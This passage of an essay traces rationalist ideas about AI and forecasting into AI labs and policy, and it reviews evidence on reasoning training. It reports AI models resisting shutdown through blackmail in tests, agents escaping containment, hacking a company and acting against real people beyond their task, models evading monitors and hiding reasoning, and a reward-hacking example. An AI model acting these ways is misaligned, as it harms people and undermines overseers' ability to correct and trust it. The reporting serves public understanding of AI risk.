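This is much stronger evidence than CFAR's. The researchers assigned people at random and scored their forecasts against later events. The benefit also lasted throughout each tournament, which ran for months. But the volunteers were unusually interested in world affairs, and the researchers scored them on the same task they were practising. Training was also only part of the project's success. Forecasters did better in teams, and better still when the organisers grouped the best of them together.

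Other researchers have tried to reduce particular biases. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game or watch a video about three biases, including the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The games immediately reduced bias scores by about 32 per cent or more, and the reduction was still at least 24 per cent two months later. The videos reduced scores by about 19 per cent both times. Players practised and got feedback on their own mistakes, which probably explains much of the difference.

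These results are averages over tests that the researchers designed to reveal the biases they had just taught. Reviews of the whole field find smaller effects. Swaryandini and colleagues reviewed randomised trials in education (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) and found that teaching students about cognitive biases improved their performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average.

### Do the skills reach everyday decisions?

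A person can learn to avoid a bias on a test and still fall for it at work. Researchers call the use of a learned skill in new situations "transfer", and they have studied it much less than the skills themselves. Hans Korteling and colleagues (2021) searched for studies of bias training that followed people for at least two weeks or tested for transfer. They found twelve usable studies, and only one examined transfer to different tasks and contexts. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training would substantially improve decisions in real life.

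A few experiments are more encouraging. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) telephoned students taking a statistics course and pretended to be running a survey about sport. One question was why the best new baseball player of the year usually does less well in his second season. Students near the end of the course were more likely to say that an outstanding first season is partly luck, while others gave explanations such as complacency. Nobody had told them that the call was related to statistics, so they had applied at least one idea from the course without being prompted.

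In a similar study, Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave the Morewedge team's training to 290 graduate students, some before and some after a business case that the students did not know was a test. The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which managers overlooked evidence about cold weather. Students trained before the case chose the bad option less often than those trained after it. The study tested one decision, made on paper in a degree course, but the students were not reminded to watch for bias when they made it.

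Scott Alexander expected little from rationalist training. In *Extreme Rationality*, posted on LessWrong in 2009, he asked what people gained from the site's techniques beyond the good sense that an intelligent person who knows some science already has. He thought he had gained clarity of mind but hardly any practical benefit. When another user invited people to list what the techniques had done for their lives, only a few replied. He also noted that Korzybski's followers had not produced an unusual number of geniuses.

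Alexander guessed that the correlation between this kind of training and success in life was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in fields such as finance. A correlation of 0.1 would account for only 1 per cent of the variation in success. If half of a group had the training, that half would be ahead by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Such a benefit could be real and still be almost impossible for one person to notice, which may be why so many graduates of these courses have had to believe without good evidence that the training did or did not help them.

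He gave several reasons for expecting a small effect. The most important was that willpower is the limiting factor, so someone who already knows what to do and doesn't do it will gain nothing from a better method of deciding. He also thought that people reason fairly well about their own affairs, even if they reason badly about politics, and that much skill is unconscious, so a pool player would not improve by studying calculus.

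For a few days he tried counting his conscious decisions, noting which he made rationally, which the special techniques might have changed, and whether he acted on the result. He almost never used the techniques, and when he did, he didn't act on the result very consistently. He didn't always follow ordinary good sense either. He wrote the essay even though he had already decided, without any special technique, that he ought to be studying.

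A commenter answered that better habits could prevent plenty of predictable mistakes. Some people train for years for a well-paid job without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. Others drive when tired but refuse to swim in Florida because of sharks. Avoiding even one of these mistakes could be worth a great deal, but a person can do that by asking a specific question, such as "What does this job pay?", and may not need a general system. The training that has worked best in experiments has also been specific.

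Sempere raised a related doubt about general semantics. Its students could have spent the same three months learning a skill such as programming, so they needed to gain more from general semantics than from the alternative. He thought a large enough randomised trial could show whether a course worked, but he knew from experience that such trials are hard to run. For CFAR's workshop, which once charged $3,900, the useful comparison would be with people who spent the same time and money on something else, such as a statistics course, but neither of CFAR's studies made that comparison.

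## How rationalist ideas reached AI laboratories and governments

The rationalists' ideas about AI have spread much further than their lessons in reasoning. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, addressed the UN Security Council about AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions. Bengio did not come from the rationalist community, but Yudkowsky had been warning for more than twenty years that people could lose control of AI.

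Grant records, published papers and the participants' own statements document much of how rationalist ideas reached AI laboratories and governments. Claims that the rationalists saved or endangered anyone rest on inference, because there can be no record of what would have happened without them.

### Three ideas and one influential book

The alignment problem is the difficulty of giving machines goals that match what people want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in 1960, warning that people had better be sure a machine's purpose was the one they really desired. Yudkowsky worked on it from about 2001 under the name "Friendly AI". Around 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell began using the term "value alignment", which MIRI adopted.

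The intelligence explosion is also older than the rationalist community. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same again. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put the argument in a simple form in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

Suppose a system has an ability of 100 and its human designers add 50 points a year. After ten years it reaches 600. If the system does the design work itself, the design effort grows with its ability, so it improves by 50 per cent a year and reaches about 5,800. But if each improvement makes the next one harder in the same proportion, the two effects cancel out and the system again gains 50 points a year. The argument therefore depends on how quickly improvements get harder, which nobody could measure in 2014.

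Instrumental convergence extends Yudkowsky's point about why a machine might resist being switched off. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give a system this reason to protect itself, as well as a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom named the idea in 2012.

Bostrom's connection with the rationalists is well documented. His Oxford institute sponsored Overcoming Bias in its early years, and he thanked Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence*. Unlike Yudkowsky, who had no degree, he had a university post and an academic publisher. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who ran a start-up investment firm, called it "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in the first of two blog posts about the danger of AI. In the second he thanked MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, for reading drafts. Musk, Altman and several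 others founded OpenAI that December.

### The ideas in laboratory and official documents

The ideas changed as machine-learning researchers adopted them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues discussed a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, and so might learn to shut off its cameras. They wrote that researchers could study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, which often led to vague speculation. Christiano had been writing about AI on LessWrong for years, but readers of the paper could work on these problems without accepting any of Yudkowsky's claims about extinction.

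AI laboratories took up the idea of instrumental convergence by testing their models for it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found that it could not. Fortune (2026) reports that in some of Anthropic's later test scenarios, its model Claude tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to stop them from shutting it down.

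Governments used similar language. At a summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the summit. At the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

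Similar wording doesn't prove that an idea came from the rationalists. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports Bengio's fear of machines with "preservation goals" of their own. This is close to Omohundro's argument, but a machine-learning professor could have reached it independently. The Bletchley wording is easier to trace because "alignment" had entered government through the laboratories, which had taken it from Russell, MIRI and their readers.

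### The people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind got its first large investment partly through Yudkowsky. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to build a machine that could do anything a human brain could do, but few investors were interested. Legg's doctoral thesis on measuring machine intelligence had already won a prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*. *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, recounts how Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in such machines. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel.

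In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) confirm the introduction and report that Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million. They also quote Hassabis as saying that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Hassabis might well have found another way to meet Thiel, so the claim that DeepMind would not exist without Yudkowsky is a guess.

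Musk became worried about AI through Hassabis. When Musk described his plan to escape Earth's dangers by colonising Mars, Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines might follow him there. Musk soon invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it, but Google bought it for $650 million. In July 2015 Musk argued about AI at a party with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital beings. Musk and Altman met a few weeks later to discuss a rival laboratory.

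Amodei led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and came to think that a $1 billion deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. He and others failed to get the board to remove Altman, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic. According to Metz and colleagues, they planned to build AI the way effective altruists thought it should be built.

Futures Garden writes that all three laboratories trace their "intellectual DNA" to the rationalists. The description suits Anthropic better than DeepMind. According to Mallaby, Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared its hope that one careful project would build the first superintelligence.

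### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder of AI safety. It gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it chose its AI grants by effective altruist principles. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The public notice of the grant disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

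*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that funding for AI safety research backed by effective altruists exceeded $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, more than double the average of the previous seven years. Hao argues that this money attracted people as well as paying for research, and that online forums then encouraged them to take jobs at the main AI companies.

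Some of the same donors invested in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and had donated to MIRI for years, owned about 1 per cent of DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz also took part in that round, and the crypto exchange FTX bought $500 million of Anthropic shares before it collapsed. Tallinn has said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the profits on AI safety. He accepts that people can fairly criticise this, but he thinks Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere.

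The computer scientist Wei Dai, another long-standing member of the community, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he expected owning shares to bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic could have found other investors, since it later raised billions from Amazon and Google. But Wei Dai's worry about bias still applies to Tallinn.

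### What came from other fields

Most of what AI companies now call safety work originated outside the rationalist community. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men, but for up to 34.7 per cent of dark-skinned women. Their work belongs to AI ethics, a field whose researchers study the harm existing systems do and often regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

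| Practice or idea | Where it mainly came from |
|---|---|
| Deep learning | Academic machine learning, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton |
| Tests for bias, and "model cards" that list a system's limits | AI ethics |
| "Red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses | Military planning and computer security |
| Training on human preferences | Academic work on teaching robots, then alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind |
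| Tests for self-copying and resistance to shutdown | Rationalists and alignment researchers close to them |

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 drew on work from several groups. OpenAI called it a "system card", after the model cards that Gebru and others had proposed, and it covered bias, hacking and the Alignment Research Center's tests. Critics who treat the whole field as a front for rationalists overlook this mix of sources.

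### Access to governments

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The American one hired Christiano as head of AI safety the following April. Open Philanthropy had been funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

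By 2026 Yudkowsky himself had access to politicians. On 4 March, about six months after he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of a meeting with "leading AI experts", including Yudkowsky. Gyges (2026) reproduces the post in a hostile newsletter article, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, and says that Yudkowsky advises Sanders on AI policy. The post shows only that Sanders asked Yudkowsky and others for their opinions.

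Public attention grew much faster in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) recounts that he had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage in building large models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Josh Marshall noted that Coxon had spent his formative years among London's rationalists. Marshall considered the community's popular ideas absurd, and its prominence among people who fear AI gave him "a lot of pause". But he added that AI would not be safe just because the people warning about it held absurd ideas.

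Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy writer, worries about how far these ideas have already spread. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), she objects that people in mainstream debate treat it as settled that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. Her main example is Elon Musk, who wants to build such AI as fast as possible. MIRI shares the premise she criticizes but draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should stop anyone from building it. Another critic, Émile Torres, is founding an institute to oppose these ideas and hopes to influence newly elected progressives in Congress, according to *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026).

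General semantics never received this kind of attention, and no government set up an institute to test Korzybski's claims. One of the movement's leaders, Hayakawa, represented California in the US Senate from 1977 to 1983, but he was best known there for proposing that English become the country's official language.

### Did the rationalists help start the race?

The community's success looks worse if its warnings encouraged people to build the thing it feared. Altman made this charge on Twitter in February 2023. In the post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot reproduces, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funded, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at almost any mental task.)

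Other accounts confirm the part about DeepMind. Altman has first-hand knowledge of the decision to start OpenAI, but he was answering Yudkowsky, who had recently blamed people like him for humanity's approaching end, and Altman may have enjoyed the irony. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is hard to believe. In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto trained a neural network that recognised objects far better than earlier programs had. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind then bid for the three researchers, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hinton's team did not need the rationalists, and large companies were competing for AI researchers three years before OpenAI existed.

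The rationalists and their allies probably had more influence on who took part and how fast they moved. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers in a single cautious project, but the founding of OpenAI ended that hope, according to LessWrong's *Book review*, a second review of Mallaby's history. Musk and another guest had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board before they backed the rival. Anthropic's founders had meant their company to be the careful one, but the review recounts that in 2022 OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot.

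Safety research also made the products better. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published a way to train a system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person compares pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour, a second program learns to predict which clip the person will prefer, and the first system learns to behave in ways that program scores highly. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to language. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the same approach for ChatGPT.

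*Gods and Demons* lists this method among several safety projects that brought OpenAI commercial success, and reports that many people who feared AI felt the company had twisted their work. Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that companies would have found a way to make their models useful anyway, and that holding the method back would have hidden what the models could do and led to a more sudden jump later. Since academics were already working on similar methods for robots, he is probably right that somebody would have tried it on language models, though nobody knows how much later.

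### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Many people who share the rationalists' fears about AI now work for the companies building the systems they worry about. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, as did Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and moved to help design the document that sets out Claude's character. The usual argument for taking such jobs is that the companies will build these systems anyway, and that if everyone who worries about the risk refuses to help, people who worry less will do the work.

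On 8 October 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had ignored warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing research he loved, and wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened much earlier. His regret is good evidence for the favourable reading of the rationalists' history, because a leading scientist who had dismissed such warnings now thinks he was wrong.

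Bengio granted that staff have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information the public lacks. But he thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. He also observed that Altman and Amodei had given Security Council speeches very similar to his own, yet had not acted as if they believed they had a choice.

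Bengio's appeal depends on how easily a company can replace the people who leave. The loss of one pretraining researcher makes little difference if the company hires another the next month, but losing many of the few people who understand the newest systems could cause a substantial delay. Those who leave also lose any chance of stopping a bad decision from inside. Bengio also told readers that his nonprofit, LawZero, needed people like them. LawZero is trying to build AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. It began with $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

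Other people have left the companies to inspect them from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he was joining METR. It had just investigated how hundreds of OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face, and he thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an equally severe incident. METR grew out of the testing team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It is legally and editorially independent of the companies, but its staff often come from the same circle as the people whose work they check. This may help them understand the systems better, but they may also share the same blind spots.

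Rationalist ideas have spread much more successfully than any means of enforcing them, and outside evaluators still have to rely on the companies to act. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but weakened the promise in 2026. When OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 in September 2026, Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that the decision looked like a good one, but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it. A review of Mallaby's book in The Wire lists earlier failed attempts to control AI, including OpenAI's nonprofit board and the Bletchley summit.

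### One university and many employers

Columbia University was the only respectable institution that backed the Technocrats, and they never recovered their standing after it disowned them in January 1933. The rationalists' work on AI has several backers, so no single one could do as much damage by withdrawing. After FTX, a major donor, collapsed in 2022, Open Philanthropy kept making grants, AI companies kept hiring, and the British and American AI safety institutes opened the following year.

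Several of these supporters are connected. Moskovitz funded both safety research and Anthropic, Karnofsky moved from the main grantmaker to Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and METR hires from the laboratories it evaluates. A scandal at Anthropic would therefore affect the reputations of several organisations. The governments that fund LawZero and the state institutes are more independent because they have their own reasons to care about AI.

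The rationalists' supporters also have a kind of influence over them that Columbia never had over Scott. Columbia gave the Technocrats rooms and respectability, and its only leverage was that it could withdraw them. AI companies pay their safety staff high salaries and often give them shares, so the people best placed to say that the companies' work should stop would lose money if it did.

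## What rationalists predicted about AI and how the predictions fared

Rationalists claim to teach better judgement, so it is fair to judge them by their forecasts. Their warning about AI combines three predictions: AI will soon become extremely capable, people will have trouble controlling it, and it will probably kill everyone. Someone could be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about extinction.

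### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky's first forecasts were badly wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects several of them for readers in the effective altruism movement. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that engineers would be able to build machines atom by atom "no later than 2010". He expected people to destroy the world with this technology unless a superintelligence arrived first. In 2001 he thought his own small team would produce an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute started a programming language called Flare for this purpose and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

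Garfinkel saw a pattern in these cases, because Yudkowsky had been very sure that another new technology would cause a disaster long before he was very sure that AI would. But Garfinkel admitted that he had picked bad forecasts on purpose and that a full survey would show a better record, so his list doesn't show how often Yudkowsky was right. He used it to argue that people should not trust Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger from AI more than any other intelligent person's who had spent a lot of time thinking about it.

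Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that most people have fewer mistakes on record only because they never predicted anything so large. He thought Yudkowsky had found an important problem early and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel answered that an original thinker's probabilities can still be inaccurate. Ngo suggested treating Yudkowsky as perhaps twice as confident as he should be and otherwise taking his views seriously.

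Another commenter explained why donors choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention need accurate probabilities as well as original ideas. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, work to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity is useful in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of all futures if the figure is 50 per cent. Garfinkel later said he should have either dropped his claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

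### The debate with Hanson

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would find a few deep insights and write a program that could run on modest computers. The program would then rewrite itself until it far surpassed its makers. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", the mass of knowledge a capable system needs.

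Yudkowsky argued that the design of a mind can't be very long, because the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. He also argued that a small difference in brain architecture separates people from chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees do no science. Garfinkel replied that a short design may still need enormous computing power to run or train.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about speed. Hanson asked about an economy that grew by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^20, in a week. Yudkowsky said this could only describe the very end of the process, after the AI had invented nanotechnology, and that some years of ordinary progress would come first. Garfinkel thought the forecast was extreme even at half that size.

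Hanson has been closer to the truth so far. Large companies build the leading AI systems with huge amounts of data and computing power, and these systems became famous and profitable long before they could match people at everything. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would improve AI now has some support. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A doubling is far smaller than the jump Yudkowsky imagined, but it suggests that the feedback he described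 has begun.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, generally expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did. In 2022 they looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for the world's best school students. Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records that Christiano put the chance of an AI that could win gold by 2025 below 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent.

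In 2024 a specialised Google system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the students, and no tools or internet, according to the conditions quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Google DeepMind announced a gold-level score two days later.

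Yudkowsky therefore did better than Christiano, but both had thought the result unlikely. Their Brier scores, in which lower is better, were

Yudkowsky: (1 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.71

Christiano: (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 0.85

A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Christiano had agreed in advance that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit" of credit for winning, because Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. A reader who had trusted the two men equally on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is a modest shift based on a single question.

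The terms were also not fully settled. The formal version of the challenge required the developers to publish the AI's code before the contest, a condition Yudkowsky thought foolish. He stood by his figure only as the chance that an AI able to win gold would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano later hoped to decide the question by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, and OpenAI's model met that test. Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In 2025 neither company's system solved problem 6, the hardest that year.

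### AI 2027

The most detailed rationalist forecast was *AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, and colleagues. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming early in 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone.

The year 2027 was only the authors' most likely year, though many readers took it as their central estimate. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each of the next few years 12 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total does not pass 50 per cent until 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, the authors' medians were later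 than the story's dates.

They have revised their forecasts several times since:

| Date | What the authors published |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario, with 2027 as the most likely year |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Measured progress is at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
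| August 2026 | Progress is at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace |
| November 2026 | All of them think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, is one that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. The pace of progress is the time a step takes in the AI 2027 scenario divided by the time it takes in reality, so if a step should take nine months and takes twelve, the pace is 75 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, first estimated the pace at about 65 per cent and raised it to about 75 per cent when more data arrived.

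The November revision was the largest. Using METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. The result therefore made the 2025 scenario look better than the more careful model they built after it. They suggested several explanations but reached no strong conclusion about what the model had got wrong.

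The scenario also got some things clearly wrong. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, which happens in the scenario by mid-2026. The forecasters had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees by then, but they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was. They called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, though they wrote this a month before Jacob Coxon's resignation made AI risk a much bigger public issue.

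### How fast AI has improved

METR measures AI by its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less certain. One kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could correspond to a true one of anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

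The tasks behind these figures have answers that someone can check. Models still do worse at work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap in figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the AI 2027 scenario implied AI could complete tasks more than 110 times as long as it did in the companies' own work. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents can already do long research projects alone. It is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because researchers can work much faster with agents that still need frequent help.

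Most forecasters outside the rationalist community expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress more than the AI experts did.

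Todd, an effective altruist who is close to the rationalists, had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He rates AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although it underestimated revenue. It forecast that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. People with a product to sell also expected fast progress, so expecting it did not require rationalist training.

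Forecasters can also overreact to good evidence. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she called this much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to her first guess, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

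### Trouble with oversight

Yudkowsky's warning about control has also gained support, though it is harder to score because he gave no rate or date. Developers usually oversee an AI agent by having a second AI read its actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. This works only if the agent writes its reasoning down and doesn't disguise it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken unless someone intervened. In December its researchers found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning,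 and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

The models in those escape tests were following instructions, so the results show what they can do but provide little evidence of what they would do unprompted. An accident at AISI is better evidence of that. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most of its testing had resumed by October.

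These events fit the prediction that capable agents would pursue a task in ways nobody had approved. They do not confirm Yudkowsky's stronger claim that a capable enough system would defeat every attempt to correct it, since AISI was able to stop its agents and change the tests. A fair assessment would also have to count the many other uses of AI that cause no such trouble.

### Did the theory describe the wrong machines?

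Some critics think the early warnings were about a kind of machine that nobody built. In the 2000s Yudkowsky wrote as if programmers would design a mind and code its goals by hand. Companies now train large networks on text and adjust them with feedback, so the system's goals aren't written in its code. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky misjudged how much computing power progress would need because he held the older view of AI as programming.

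Another early argument relied on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising some quantity. By 2016 Yudkowsky was using arguments of this type in introductory talks to explain why an advanced AI would pursue its goals relentlessly. The researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some quantity, even if only "doing exactly this", so the theorem doesn't show that a machine will be dangerous. Garfinkel agrees and says that people now rarely make the argument.

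Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that modern methods make the problem worse, because engineers grow these systems instead of designing them. A programmer can read a goal written in code, but someone who trains a network has to guess from its behavior what it has learned. The argument that a machine will protect itself and gather resources also applies to any system that pursues goals, however it acquired those goals.

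This is a good answer to the claim that the old warnings are irrelevant. It doesn't justify some people's near-certainty about them, because language models also differ from the imagined machines in ways that may help. They learn a great deal from their training text about what people want, and many still write out enough of their reasoning for a monitor to read.

### Extinction

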